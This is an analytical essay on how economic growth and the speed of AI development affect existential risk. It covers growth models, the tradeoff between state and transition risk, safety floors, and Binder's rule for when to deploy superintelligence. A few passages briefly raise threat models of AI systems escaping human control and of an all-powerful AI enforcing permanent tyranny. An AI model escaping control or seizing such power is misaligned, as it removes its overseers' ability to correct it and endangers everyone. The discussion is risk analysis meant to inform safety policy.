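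A lasting increase in growth would matter much more. Permanently doubling the speed of technological progress would cut the cumulative risk at least in half, raising the chance of survival to 80 percent or more. Faster growth can also make people more careful in advance, because a more valuable future is worth more protection. This effect does not add to the benefit of the ten-year leap, because the simulated planner is not yet giving up any consumption for protection.

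This time of perils is not short by Thorstad's standard, because the hazard takes about thirteen centuries after the peak to fall to 0.1 percent a century. Humanity is more likely than not to survive only because the risk is lower than his 20 percent, at about 13 percent in the first century after the peak, and keeps falling.

Growth also has to continue. The safe state in this model is a hazard that keeps shrinking because people keep getting richer and spending more of their wealth on safety. With the simulation's values, catastrophe becomes certain again if technology ever slows to growth proportional to the fifth power of time or less, which is very fast by ordinary standards but slower than any steady percentage rate.

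### When policy falls short

In the simulation, x falls by at least 1.2 percent a year once the planner begins to act, so a century later society is giving up at least 70 percent of what it could consume for safety. People still get richer, because technology grows faster than x falls. Ord estimated that the world spent only about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020. Aschenbrenner and Trammell think this greatly understates the effort, because it leaves out spending that also serves other purposes and consumption lost to regulation. Even so, the world now gives up far less for safety than the planner eventually would.

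They also acknowledge that their policy results assume that policy is optimal, or eventually will be. They cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argued in 2024 that governments do far less about existential risk than they should, even if they discount the future at conventional rates. Thorstad similarly argues that each country prefers to leave the cost of safety to others, since it benefits from the safety they pay for, and that elections reward quick results.

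How much damage this does depends on the kind of failure. Suppose the planner permanently gives the future only a fifth of its proper weight. By a rough calculation from the model's formulas, the hazard then peaks at about 0.5 percent a year, about 80 years from now instead of 25, and the chance of survival drops from 65 percent to roughly 25 percent. But the hazard still eventually falls at the same long-run rate, so faster growth still lowers total risk. If nobody ever gives up anything for safety, the hazard rises without limit as technology advances, so no safe state exists and faster growth only makes the catastrophe happen sooner.

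A third possibility is that safety policy improves at a rate that doesn't depend on how fast technology grows. Aschenbrenner and Trammell illustrate this with a hazard rate of A times x, where A is the level of technology and x shrinks in proportion to 1/(1+t)² as policy improves. If technology grows like the square root of 1+t, the total risk over time is finite and survival is possible. If it grows like the 1.5th power of 1+t, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain. They conclude that slowing technology lowers risk only if the failure of policy is severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefit of getting rich sooner.

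In a comment that a reader quoted in the discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Shulman argued that a model with a single planner for the whole world assumes away almost the entire problem. Such a planner would spend nothing on nuclear weapons, and after SARS would have built the defences that could have stopped COVID-19. Real governments build dangerous things because they fear being conquered or overtaken, whether they are rich or poor. If he is right, rivalry rather than poverty keeps x high.

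This is the most serious problem for the economic argument. A richer country may value survival more and still arm itself against a neighbour it fears, because restraint would leave it exposed and do little to lower the total danger. Growth might still help indirectly, by paying for monitoring or giving even the winner of a war more to lose, but the model contains no rivals and so cannot show this. Thorstad concedes that rising wealth may be enough to prevent the most extreme warming, though not irresponsible levels of environmental damage. Existential risks from weapons and AI look harder to prevent than extreme warming, because one actor's restraint can be another's advantage.

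### Aligned superintelligence as the safe state

Many people who expect the danger to end soon expect AI to end it. In the comments under Riley Harris's *Summary* (2023) of Thorstad's paper, a reader called Larks objected that this is the main reason most people believe in the time of perils, and that relegating it to a footnote left the strongest opposing argument unanswered. Another reader, titotal, replied that the claim needs much more proof than it usually gets. In Thorstad's first model, an aligned AI that permanently halved a risk of 20 percent a century would raise the value of the future only from four centuries to nine.

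Wei Dai, another commenter, asked what could keep the risk at 10 percent a century for ever. Once a civilisation has made nearly every possible discovery, no new technology will surprise it, and it can build defences against every known threat. A lasting risk would then require a threat that nothing can stop, such as a collapse of the physical vacuum, or one whose defence costs more than anyone will pay alone. He put the chance that such a threat exists at perhaps 20 percent.

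This is the kind of mechanism Thorstad found missing from the appeals to wisdom. It makes a safe state plausible, but gives less reason to think humanity will reach one. The AI would itself be one of the known threats. Gerald Monroe, a self-described software engineer working in AI, argued in the same thread that as long as AI systems are much more capable than people, there is some chance in every century that they will escape control.

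For the hazard to stay low, the system would have to remain aligned through every copy, upgrade and successor. If it had a 1 percent chance of failing catastrophically in each century, humanity would have a 37 percent chance of lasting a hundred centuries. A 50 percent chance of lasting a million years requires an average risk of about 0.007 percent a century. Even a low constant failure rate eventually makes catastrophe nearly certain, so the system would also have to become more reliable over time.

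To bring about a safe state, an aligned AI system would have to protect against nearly every large danger, including other people's AI. If it removed nine-tenths of a 20 percent risk per century, the remaining 2 percent would still make catastrophe more likely than not within about 35 centuries. An aligned system that cannot prevent a rival from building an unaligned one would not end the danger. Whoever runs the system would have to be able to stop such projects anywhere in the world, by agreement or by force.

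An AI powerful enough to suppress every other threat would itself be a danger, since a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might count as an existential catastrophe. Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft explicitly leaves irreversible global authoritarianism out of its model, so the argument that wealth brings safety does not cover it. The closer an AI comes to having this power, the more it matters who controls it and whether anyone can correct them.

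## When faster development adds risk

The case for speed assumes that the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, and that work on safeguards speeds up along with everything else. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI, and if either fails, faster development can raise the total risk.

### When the hazard depends on speed

As examples of transition risk, Aschenbrenner and Trammell give in their slides a frontier virology laboratory and the building of an AI whose effects are unknown but immediate. They model such risks by making the hazard rate proportional to a power of the speed of progress:

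δ ∝ Ȧ^ζ

Here Ȧ is again the number of technology levels gained per year, and the exponent ζ (zeta) measures how strongly the hazard responds to it. If ζ is 0, speed has no effect on the hazard, and all the risk is state risk.

The risk of advancing through a given stretch of technology is the hazard rate multiplied by the time it takes. Doubling the speed multiplies the hazard rate by 2^ζ and halves the time, so it multiplies the risk by 2^(ζ−1).

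| ζ | Hazard rate at double speed | Risk of the whole stretch at double speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | halved |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 0.7 times |
| 1 | 2 times | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times | 1.4 times |
| 2 | 4 times | doubled |

In a 2019 paper, Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain one that destroys civilisation. In this analogy, ζ describes whether drawing several balls at once is more dangerous than drawing them one after another. Later balls may also be worse than earlier ones, but that doesn't change how speed affects the risk from a given stretch of development.

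### Jones's models, where only stopping helps

The economist Charles Jones built two models that, according to Aschenbrenner and Trammell, amount to setting ζ at 1. In his 2016 "Russian roulette" model, every proportional advance in technology carries the same chance of catastrophe. His 2024 model of AI risk works in much the same way. Ten advances with a 1 percent chance each carry a 9.6 percent chance of catastrophe in total, whether they take an hour or a decade. Since the total risk depends only on the number of advances, the only decision left is when to stop.

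Suppose a planner faces a 0.1 percent chance of extinction with each 1 percent rise in consumption. The rise is worth 1 percent of a year's consumption in every future year, while the risk reduces the expected value of every future year of life by 0.1 percent. So the planner should keep raising consumption as long as a year of life is worth less than about ten years' consumption. Aschenbrenner and Trammell put the value of a year of life at about four years' consumption today. This ratio rises as people get richer, because extra consumption becomes less valuable to them, and how fast it rises depends on γ, the measure of that decline introduced in the previous section.

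| γ | Planner stops when consumption has risen | Chance of extinction on the way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 400-fold | 45% |
| 1.5 | 4-fold | 13% |
| 2 | 2.2-fold | 8% |

The table does not include speed, so a fast developer and a slow one who stop at the same level have run the same risk. Standing still is safe in these models because they contain no state risk, so a planner who wanted only to minimise risk would stop at once.

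*AI acceleration*, in the newsletter Faster, Please!, summarizes Jones's finding that even infinite wealth might not justify risking extinction. When γ is above 1, consumption can raise the value of a year of life only up to a limit. With γ at 1.5 and the same starting ratio of four, infinite consumption would make each year 1.5 times as valuable as it is now, so it would justify at most a one-in-three chance of extinction. Jones makes an exception for AI that lengthens lives, since the extra years offset the years people stand to lose.

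### Why ζ might exceed 1 for AI

Setting ζ at 1 makes sense if the danger of each experiment doesn't depend on what else is going on. This may not hold for AI, partly because people need time to learn from one system before building the next. Suppose a flaw in a new model takes four months to show. A developer who trains a successor every six months can correct the flaw in the next model, but one who trains a successor every three months will build the next model before the flaw shows.

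Suppose that ten steps lie ahead, each adding 0.02 to cumulative risk if taken today, and that safety work halves that amount every five years. The total chance of catastrophe is 10.9 percent at one step a year, 13.9 percent at two, 15.8 percent at four, and 18.1 percent if developers take all ten steps immediately. Going from one step a year to two corresponds to a ζ of about 1.4, and going from two to four corresponds to a ζ of about 1.2. The harm from lost learning therefore has a ceiling, which developers reach if they take every step before safety work can lower the risk.

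Faster development also puts several untested systems into the world at once. If a fixed number of evaluators must check twice as many systems a year, each system gets half the attention. If halving the attention doubles the risk from each system, the total risk per year quadruples, so ζ is 2. New systems can interact, too. Four systems released together form six untested pairs. If developers instead release them one at a time and study each before releasing the next, each new system interacts only with systems that people already understand. The number of untested pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of systems released together, which again suggests a ζ near 2.

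Both arguments depend on testing capacity staying the same while development speeds up. Developers could bring ζ closer to 1 by hiring more evaluators or using AI to do some of the testing. Nobody has measured ζ. Gan sets it to 1 for the part of the hazard that comes from gaining capability, and acknowledges that some of his results depend on this.

If ζ is above 1, an uneven pace is more dangerous than a steady one that makes the same progress in the same time, so catching up after a pause adds risk. Suppose that ζ is 2, that progress at one level a year carries a transition hazard of 1 percent a year, and that developers have two years to gain two levels. They add 0.02 to cumulative risk if they keep a steady pace, and 0.04 if they stop for a year and gain both levels in the next.

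Progress can be uneven even without a pause. In Gan's scenario, research speed rises 28-fold during the 18 months of development at full speed. With ζ at 1, this acceleration does not change the transition risk per unit of capability. If ζ were 2, a unit gained at the end would be 28 times as dangerous as one gained at the start, even before counting the greater danger of stronger models. The case for limiting the fastest phase of AI development therefore depends a great deal on ζ.

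### The safest speed

When a world faces both kinds of risk, the danger of going too slowly has to be weighed against the danger of going too fast. Let v now stand for speed, in technology levels per year, instead of for the value of the future. Let a be the state hazard per year, and suppose that ζ is 2, so that the transition hazard per year is b times v². Each level lasts 1/v years, so the risk of passing through one level is

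a/v + b·v

Faster development reduces the first term and increases the second. The sum is smallest at a speed of √(a/b), where the two terms are equal. The table applies the formula to two imaginary worlds, one where a is 0.1 and b is 0.025, and one where the values are swapped.

| Speed (levels per year) | Risk per level, a = 0.1 and b = 0.025 | Risk per level, a = 0.025 and b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
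| 0.5 | 0.2125 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.2125 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.406 |

Suppose both worlds now move at one level a year. They face the same risk, but the first should double its speed and the second should halve it. Two people can therefore agree on how dangerous AI development is but disagree about whether to speed up or slow down, if one thinks most of the danger comes from existing systems and the other thinks most of it comes from building new ones.

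In both worlds, going twice or half as fast as the safest speed raises the risk by only a quarter. Because of the square root, the safest speed also changes proportionally less than the hazards do. For example, a fourfold rise in state hazard only doubles the safest speed.

The value of ζ matters more. For any ζ above 1, the safest speed is

v = (a / (b·(ζ − 1)))^(1/ζ)

| ζ | Safest speed, a = 0.1 and b = 0.025 | Safest speed, a = 0.025 and b = 0.1 |
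|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 12 | 1.2 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

As ζ falls towards 1, the safest speed grows without limit, because at ζ = 1 going faster adds no transition risk. Someone confident that ζ is only slightly above 1 will usually favour faster development, even in the second world, while someone who thinks ζ is 2 or more has to compare a with b.

The formula applies to a stretch of development that humanity will cross sooner or later, so it doesn't cover stopping permanently. Aschenbrenner and Trammell point out that when all the risk is transition risk, stopping is the safest path, yet slowing down can still be worse than speeding up. If ζ is 0.5, moving at a quarter of the speed doubles the risk of every stretch, while stopping removes it.

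### A planner who responds to the danger

Aschenbrenner and Trammell also ask what happens when their planner can give up consumption to make new technology safer. If nobody responds to the danger, the effect of speed is the one in the first table, and ζ = 1 is the dividing line. Once the planner is already making sacrifices, a brief acceleration lowers risk as long as

ζ < 1 + β/(γ − 1)

where β measures how strongly restraint lowers the hazard. With the values from their simulation, a β of 2 and a γ of 1.5, the dividing line rises from 1 to 5.

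Greater danger makes safety worth more, so the planner spends more on it. Suppose that ζ is 2 and one stretch of development goes twice as fast. If the planner did not respond, the hazard rate would quadruple and the total risk over that stretch would double. In the model, the planner instead cuts consumption by about 43 percent during the stretch, and the hazard rate rises by only 32 percent. Since the stretch takes half as long, its total risk falls by about a third.

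Few governments would cut consumption by 43 percent because technology was advancing quickly. A planner less willing to give up consumption would not do so either. With γ at 3, the cut is smaller and doubling the speed leaves the risk unchanged. In the simulation, the planner does not start sacrificing consumption for about another 25 years. Until then the dividing line is still ζ = 1, so on these assumptions a modest acceleration today would add transition risk whenever ζ exceeds 1.

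The result also depends on the assumption that one sacrifice protects against every experiment under way. Aschenbrenner and Trammell give the example of two experiments whose risk society can halve by halving its consumption. People must live on half their consumption for two periods if the experiments happen one after the other, but for only one period if they happen together. The assumption is reasonable for monitoring wastewater to detect a pandemic early, which works just as well for ten laboratories as for one, but not for safety equipment that every laboratory needs. In AI, a shared system for reporting incidents resembles the wastewater monitoring, and testing each new model resembles the equipment.

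Aschenbrenner and Trammell prove the result only for brief accelerations. In this model, a longer acceleration can also raise or lower the value of the future, because faster progress brings danger at once and higher consumption only later. They say the exercise offers limited lessons and think that, in other plausible models, policy probably would not make acceleration safer.

### From "faster is safer" to a safest growth rate

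The paper's main claim has changed between versions. In the 2024 working paper, Aschenbrenner and Trammell wrote that acceleration typically decreases the risk that an existential catastrophe ever occurs. In the December 2024 draft, they made exceptions for extreme policy failures and for cases where acceleration contributes to risk directly. In the December 2025 abstract, they write instead that the growth rate with the lowest risk "is typically positive and may easily be high".

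The 2024 claim implies that the world should go faster, whatever its present speed. The 2025 claim is that there is a best speed, which may be above or below the current one. In the second imaginary world, the safest speed is half the current one.

Aschenbrenner and Trammell write that the safest growth rate stays above zero as long as there is any state risk at all, but it can still be very slow. The formula a/v + b·v shows why it stays above zero, since the first term grows without limit as the speed approaches zero. But if the state hazard is 0.01 percent a year and b is 0.1, the safest speed is about 0.03 levels a year, which would look like a halt to a world used to one level a year. 2PM, a business newsletter, concluded from the paper that caution belongs in steering and not in braking, but that holds only for a world below its safest speed.

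In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) study AI that could transform the economy. They emphasize safeguards rather than the growth rate, and conclude that the world needs stronger safeguards to balance the economic benefits against the prevention of irreversible harm. The timing of those safeguards matters if the plan is to grow rich enough to buy safety. If the dangerous step comes before people can pay for protection, faster development brings forward both the step and the wealth, and the wealth still comes too late.

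### When AI speeds up and safeguards do not

Even if the hazard doesn't depend on speed, acceleration adds risk when it speeds up dangerous technology but not protection. In Aschenbrenner and Trammell's counterexample from the previous section, the hazard rate is A·x, where A is the dangerous technology and x falls in proportion to 1/(1+t)² as safety policy improves, whatever happens to A.

If A grows like (1+t)^k, the hazard rate changes like (1+t)^(k−2), and the total hazard over all time is finite only if k is below 1. The table gives the chance of survival for four values of k, with t in decades and a hazard rate that starts at 0.1 per decade.

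| Growth of dangerous technology | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (k = 0) | 91% | 91% | 90% | 90% |
| k = 0.5 | 87% | 84% | 82% | 82% |
| k = 1 | 79% | 63% | 50% | 0% |
| k = 1.5 | 63% | 16% | 0.2% | 0% |

Raising k from 0.5 to 1.5 lowers the chance of surviving forever from 82 percent to zero. Here, in a reversal of the earlier result, stopping technological progress is the safest choice because safety policy keeps improving while technology stands still.

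Comparing different kinds of acceleration makes the role of balance clearer. Each case starts from k = 0.5 and runs technology, safeguards or both through the same schedule at double speed.

| What runs at double speed | Chance of surviving for ever |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 82% |
| Dangerous technology only | 77% |
| Both | 90% |
| Safeguards only | 92% |

Doubling the speed of all development halves the cumulative risk, as in the model with state risk alone, but doubling the speed of only the dangerous part increases it. The argument for general acceleration therefore gives little reason to accelerate AI in particular, unless AI speeds up the safeguards at least as much.

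There is reason to expect safeguards to fall behind. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, a research organisation, argued in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. Decisions that are hard to reverse would then come in quick succession, but elections, court cases and treaty negotiations do not speed up with technology. If a century of change took place in ten years, a government would face forty years' worth of it in a four-year term.

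Slow institutions don't necessarily make faster development riskier, though. If regulators need three years to write rules for each new technology, however many they are working on, every technology spends three years without rules at any pace of development. At double speed, twice as many technologies lack rules at any one time, but the development period lasts half as long, so total exposure is the same, as with a ζ of 1.

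Faster development adds more risk when regulators have limited capacity. Suppose that forty dangerous technologies are coming, that regulators can make two of them safe each year, and that each one still waiting adds 0.05 percent a year to the hazard. If two arrive each year, regulators keep up. If four arrive each year, the backlog reaches twenty after a decade and takes another decade to clear, which adds 0.10 to cumulative risk. If eight arrive each year, the backlog adds 0.15. More staff, money or useful AI tools could raise the regulators' capacity, but some safeguards require rival governments to trust each other, and it's much less clear that money or software could speed that up.

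### Speeding protective technologies first

If the balance between danger and protection matters more than the overall pace, the obvious policy is to change it. Bostrom called this differential technological development, the principle that people should slow dangerous technologies and speed up those that reduce existential risk. Aschenbrenner and Trammell accept the idea for pandemics, writing that supporting vaccines while discouraging technology for engineering pathogens may well lower risk more than speeding or slowing all research.

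A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* similarly argued that society could flatten the risk curve by spending a larger share of its resources on safety while keeping growth the same. He thought most people worried about existential risk were trying to do this rather than slow growth.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes growth models by Jones (2016) and Aschenbrenner in which inventors choose between conventional and safety technology, and societies put more weight on safety as they grow richer. A government that wanted protection sooner could fund safety technology now instead of waiting for rising wealth to change people's priorities.

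Gan models such a policy, called a "safety floor", for an AI laboratory. It moves computing power from customers to safety research without reducing the research that makes models more capable, so it doesn't delay any milestones. In his scenario, a laboratory at full speed gives 50 percent of its computing power to capability research, 45 percent to customers and 5 percent to safety. If it moves 20 percentage points from customers to safety, raising the safety share to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 46 percent by Gan's formulas. Customers lose about a quarter of the value of the service in each month of the 18-month period.

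The floor also does better if safety research turns out to be useless, because it leaves the risk unchanged. In that case, Gan finds that slowing capability research by capping its computing power would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because it would lengthen exposure without any learning. Both results depend on his assumption about transition risk. With ζ above 1, slower research would bring some benefit even without learning.

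More resources speed up safety research only to a point. Gan assumes that half of the normal growth in safety knowledge needs no dedicated computing power, because it comes from things like studying models already in use. The other half grows with computing power, but with diminishing returns. Multiplying the safety share by 20, so that safety research uses all of the laboratory's chips, makes knowledge grow only 2.74 times as fast. That figure rests on assumptions, but it illustrates why a laboratory might be unable to match a large acceleration in capabilities just by devoting more resources to safety.

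Regulators would also have to tell protective research from dangerous research. Gan notes that inspectors can detect large amounts of computing power and can distinguish training a model from running it for customers, but find it harder to distinguish safety research from capability research. A laboratory required to use a quarter of its chips for safety would have a reason to label as much work as possible as safety research. Biology has the same difficulty, since a laboratory that studies a dangerous virus to make a vaccine could also cause an outbreak.

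Protective technology also has to reach the people it protects. Researchers may design a vaccine in days, but factories must then produce it and health workers must give it to billions of people. A method for detecting dangerous behaviour in AI systems lowers the hazard only once the developers of dangerous systems use it. So the protective work most worth starting early is work that extra money or better AI could not speed up later, such as building vaccine factories, training inspectors and negotiating agreements between rivals.

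## How long to wait before deploying superintelligence

Building vaccine factories and reaching agreements between rivals takes years, during which humanity faces nuclear weapons, engineered pandemics and other dangers without an aligned superintelligence to help. Binder modelled this trade-off in 2021. To judge whether a month's delay is worthwhile, Gan uses a condition that he traces to Binder's model and to Bostrom.

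In Binder's model, humanity faces a background hazard of δ a year from everything other than superintelligence. It can build and deploy a superintelligent system at any moment. If the system is aligned, humanity reaches a "win-state" and achieves its full potential; otherwise it goes extinct. The chance that deployment causes extinction is the deployment risk, r, which falls as safety research continues. The only goal is to make a win-state as likely as possible, so how well people live in the meantime doesn't count.

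Binder also assumes that any attempt to build the system succeeds. The choice between trying now and waiting is the same even if an attempt might fail with little loss.

### The stopping rule

To reach a win-state by deploying in year t, humanity has to survive until then, and the system has to be aligned. The chance of both is

P(t) = S(t) · (1 − r(t))

where S(t) is the chance of surviving the background hazard up to year t. Waiting another year shrinks S by the proportion δ, but 1 − r grows because research lowers r. Waiting pays as long as 1 − r grows by a larger proportion than δ, and the best time to deploy is when the two are equal:

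(yearly rise in 1 − r) / (1 − r) = δ

The gain from waiting should be measured as a proportion of the current chance of success, because the background hazard does no extra harm in worlds where the deployment would have failed anyway. Suppose that a system built today has a 50 percent chance of being aligned, that another year of research would raise this to 51 percent, and that the background hazard is 1.5 percent a year. Waiting the year raises the overall chance of success slightly, from 50 to 50.2 percent, because going from 50 to 51 is a proportional gain of 2 percent, which is larger than the hazard.

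If r falls at a steady rate λ, research adds λ·r to the chance of alignment each year. Setting λ·r/(1 − r) equal to δ gives the highest deployment risk worth accepting:

r* = δ / (δ + λ)

Today's risk doesn't appear in this formula and affects only how long humanity has to wait for r to fall to r*. The table assumes that r is 20 percent today and falls at 10 percent a year, compounding continuously.

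| Background hazard | Highest acceptable risk | Wait | Chance of success | Chance if deployed at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 1% | 30 years | 96% | 80% |
| 1% a year | 9% | 8 years | 84% | 80% |
| 2.5% a year | 20% | none | 80% | 80% |

If the hazard is 0.1 percent a year, the best wait is 30 years, and deploying 20 years too early lowers the chance of success more than deploying 20 years too late. The chance would be about 92 percent after ten years and 95 percent after fifty. But if humanity waited 30 years because it believed the hazard was 0.1 percent, and it was actually 1 percent, the chance of success would be 73 percent, lower than if it had deployed immediately.

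Faster safety research can lengthen or shorten the optimal wait, because it makes each year of waiting more valuable but also brings transition risk down to an acceptable level sooner.

| Yearly fall in deployment risk | Wait at 0.1% hazard | Chance of success | Wait at 1% hazard | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 72 years | 89% | none | 80% |
| 10% | 30 years | 96% | 8 years | 84% |
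| 50% | 9 years | 99% | 5 years | 94% |

People who are pessimistic about safety research may therefore want a very long delay or none at all, depending on the background hazard.

Even if research could make the system perfectly safe, waiting is not worthwhile once humanity's chance of surviving the wait drops below the chance of success today. If the risk of failure today, r, is 20 percent, the upper limit on a worthwhile wait is about 223 years at an annual background hazard of 0.1 percent, and 22 years at 1 percent. Binder concludes that if the background hazard never falls below some positive level, humanity should eventually deploy no matter how dangerous the system is, because waiting forever, like permanent stagnation, ends in catastrophe.

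The rule depends only on the current rate of progress, so it can be a poor guide when progress comes in jumps. If research has stalled, the rule is to deploy, even if a new method will cut r from 20 to 5 percent in 15 years. At a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, waiting for that method raises the chance of success from 80 to 94 percent. Binder notes the problem in a footnote.

### How large the background hazard is without AI

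The best-supported figure is for the risk of natural extinction. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) limits this risk using how long humans have already survived. If the chance of natural extinction were one in 10,000 a year, a species would have only about one chance in 500 million of lasting the 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed. The paper concludes that the yearly risk is almost certainly below one in 14,000, and probably below one in 870,000 based on the two million years of the whole genus *Homo*.

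One objection is that only a species that had survived could do this calculation, so it would look back on an unbroken record even if extinction were common. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors reply that if extinction were common, the survivors would probably have become capable of science unusually early, and so would have a short record. In their model where that ability arises by a single chance event, correcting for this bias raises the bounds by less than a factor of two. The bounds fail if becoming capable of science takes a fixed time close to 200,000 years, but they find this implausible.

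These bounds don't cover dangers that earlier humans didn't face. The usual source for those is Ord's personal estimates from 2020, which cover the following century. He put the risk of existential catastrophe at about one in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, one in 30 each for engineered pandemics and dangers that nobody has foreseen, and one in 50 for other human-made risks. Ord warned readers not to take the numbers as precise. *The Precipice*, as quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, says their purpose is "to show the right order of magnitude".

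McAleese added up the state risks in Ord's list and got about 0.003 percent a year. He observed that at that rate humanity could delay superintelligence for a thousand years without accumulating much risk. Engineered pathogens and the other risks from future technology are far larger, together about 8 percent a century. The table applies Binder's formula to these figures, again with r starting at 20 percent and falling at 10 percent a year.

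| What the background hazard includes | Hazard a year | Highest acceptable risk | Wait | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural extinction only, at one in 870,000 | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 98 years | 99.99% |
| State risks, by Ord's estimates | 0.003% | 0.03% | 65 years | 99.8% |
| State risks and engineered pandemics | 0.04% | 0.4% | 40 years | 98% |
| Everything except AI, by Ord's estimates | 0.09% | 0.9% | 31 years | 96% |

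Binder's illustrative 0.1 percent is close to Ord's total for all risks except AI. On any of these figures, delay lowers total risk for several decades, provided that research reduces r by a tenth each year. A tenfold error in the hazard changes the wait by only about 23 years.

McAleese's own guesses favour delay more strongly. He supposed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and guessed that research would lower this risk by one percentage point a year, reaching zero in 50 years. Under Binder's rule, any background hazard below 1 percent a year then justifies waiting the full 50 years. With Ord's total for the other risks, the chance of success after waiting would be 96 percent, against 50 percent for deploying at once. This result depends heavily on the assumption that research lowers the risk at a constant rate.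 McAleese thought that if returns to research diminish, another year of delay would eventually add more danger from other technologies than it removed from AI.

He was also unsure whether the risks from new technologies should count for or against delay. These are mostly transition risks, which a constant yearly hazard describes poorly. Suppose there is no other background hazard, but a new technology in year ten will bring an 8 percent chance of extinction unless an aligned superintelligence is already there to contain it. By then r has fallen from 20 to 7.4 percent. Deploying just before the technology arrives gives a 93 percent chance of success, while waiting until after it arrives gives at most 92 percent. If the technology arrives in year eight instead, r is still 9 percent, and it is better to live through the danger and keep improving the system. Bostrom's argument for developing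 superintelligence before other dangerous technologies therefore depends on how safe the system is by the time they arrive.

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk given in February 2024, Ord repeated his 2020 estimates for nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and AI, and said that none had changed much. He judged that climate risk had fallen, because the worst emissions path now looked unlikely and climate scientists had become more confident that a given amount of carbon would not cause extreme warming. He thought nuclear risk had risen, because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last major arms treaty between Russia and the United States was due to lapse in 2026, and funding for arms control work had collapsed. For pandemics, he saw faster vaccine development but also continuing research on more dangerous pathogens.

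Other forecasters rank the dangers differently from Ord, who puts engineered pandemics far above nuclear war. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that both groups thought biological risks less likely to cause human extinction than nuclear weapons or AI. Even if engineered pandemics carried no existential risk, Ord's remaining risks would total about 0.06 percent a year, and the wait would lengthen only from 31 to about 36 years.

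### Why one government would deploy sooner

Binder's first warning is that few actors care only about humanity's survival. A government also cares about its own survival, and it could perish in a war that leaves most of the world alive. Binder suggests that a government under threat of nuclear war might put its own hazard near 1 percent a year, even in fairly peaceful times. It would then deploy after eight years, at a risk of 9 percent. If humanity's background hazard is 0.1 percent a year, this lowers humanity's chance of success from 96 to 90 percent.

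For nuclear war alone, 1 percent a year is high. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 4 percent chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, which is about 0.05 percent a year. But governments can fall in other ways, and in a race for superintelligence they may fear a rival's victory most. In the formula, the chance that a rival wins counts as a background hazard. If a government sees a 5 percent chance each year that its rival will build the system first, and regards that as equal to its own destruction, its highest acceptable risk is 33 percent and it deploys at once. With r at 20 percent, any hazard above 2.5 percent a year leads to immediate deployment.

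*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a similar tradeoff for two states competing to deploy advanced AI. As in Binder's model, more research time makes alignment more likely, and with endless research it becomes nearly certain. A state that waits gives up the prize for deploying first.

Self-interest doesn't always favour haste, however. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models two states that each choose either to race for superintelligence, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, or to pause. The model sets the value of a safe victory at 1 and measures the harm from losing control of the system, C, on the same scale. Loss of control ruins both states, whichever one causes it.

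In a simplified case, two evenly matched states compete and the winner takes everything. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely later, which is worth 0.5. A state that races while the other pauses is sure to win but has a 15 percent chance of losing control of the system, so racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15C, where C is how bad extinction is relative to how good victory is. Racing is better only if C is below about 2.3. If the loser would still get 30 percent of the benefits, a joint pause is worth 0.65 and the limit drops to about 1.3. A government that thinks extinction is more than about twice as bad as victory is good therefore has a selfish reason to pause, as long as its rival does too.

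Roussel and colleagues model only two states, each of which chooses to race or pause. In some cases both states prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each fears that the other will race while it pauses. In others the leading state pauses and the weaker one races to catch up. When the two are nearly level and think loss of control would be less bad, both race, even if they expect it to end in ruin. The results depend on how bad governments believe a loss of control would be. Still, the model shows that a higher hazard for one state need not lead it to deploy earlier, if it fears the system more than it fears its rival.

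The interests of people alive now can differ in the same way from those of humanity over the long run. Bostrom (2026) counts only the interests of existing people and finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting.

### When better safety research raises the risk

Binder also warns that publishing a safety technique could make an existential catastrophe more likely. If the technique lowers r from above a government's limit to just below it, that government will deploy, even though r may still be well above the limit that would be best for humanity. Binder calls this risk compensation.

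The harm from publishing a technique depends on what the government would have done otherwise. Suppose that r is 30 percent and that the government will deploy once r falls to 9 percent. A published technique cuts r to 8 percent, so the government deploys at once, and humanity's chance of success is 92 percent. Without the technique, the government would wait about 12 years for r to reach 9 percent and then deploy. Humanity's chance of success would be 90 percent, so publication helps.

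Publication does harm if the 12 years would have brought something better. If governments used the time to agree that everyone would wait until r fell to 1 percent, humanity's chance of success would be 96 percent. On these invented numbers, publishing lowers the chance of success only if such an agreement is more than about 37 percent likely. Binder's warning is therefore strongest where governments are holding back only because the system is still too dangerous to use, and where talks are making progress. Where competition is fierce and nobody expects an agreement, the hasty government would deploy anyway, so the warning is weakest.

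### What the model leaves out

The background hazard in Binder's model doesn't depend on AI. But AI systems short of superintelligence could raise it during the wait by helping people build weapons or by escaping control. Raising the hazard from 0.1 to 2.5 percent a year reduces the optimal wait from 30 years to zero.

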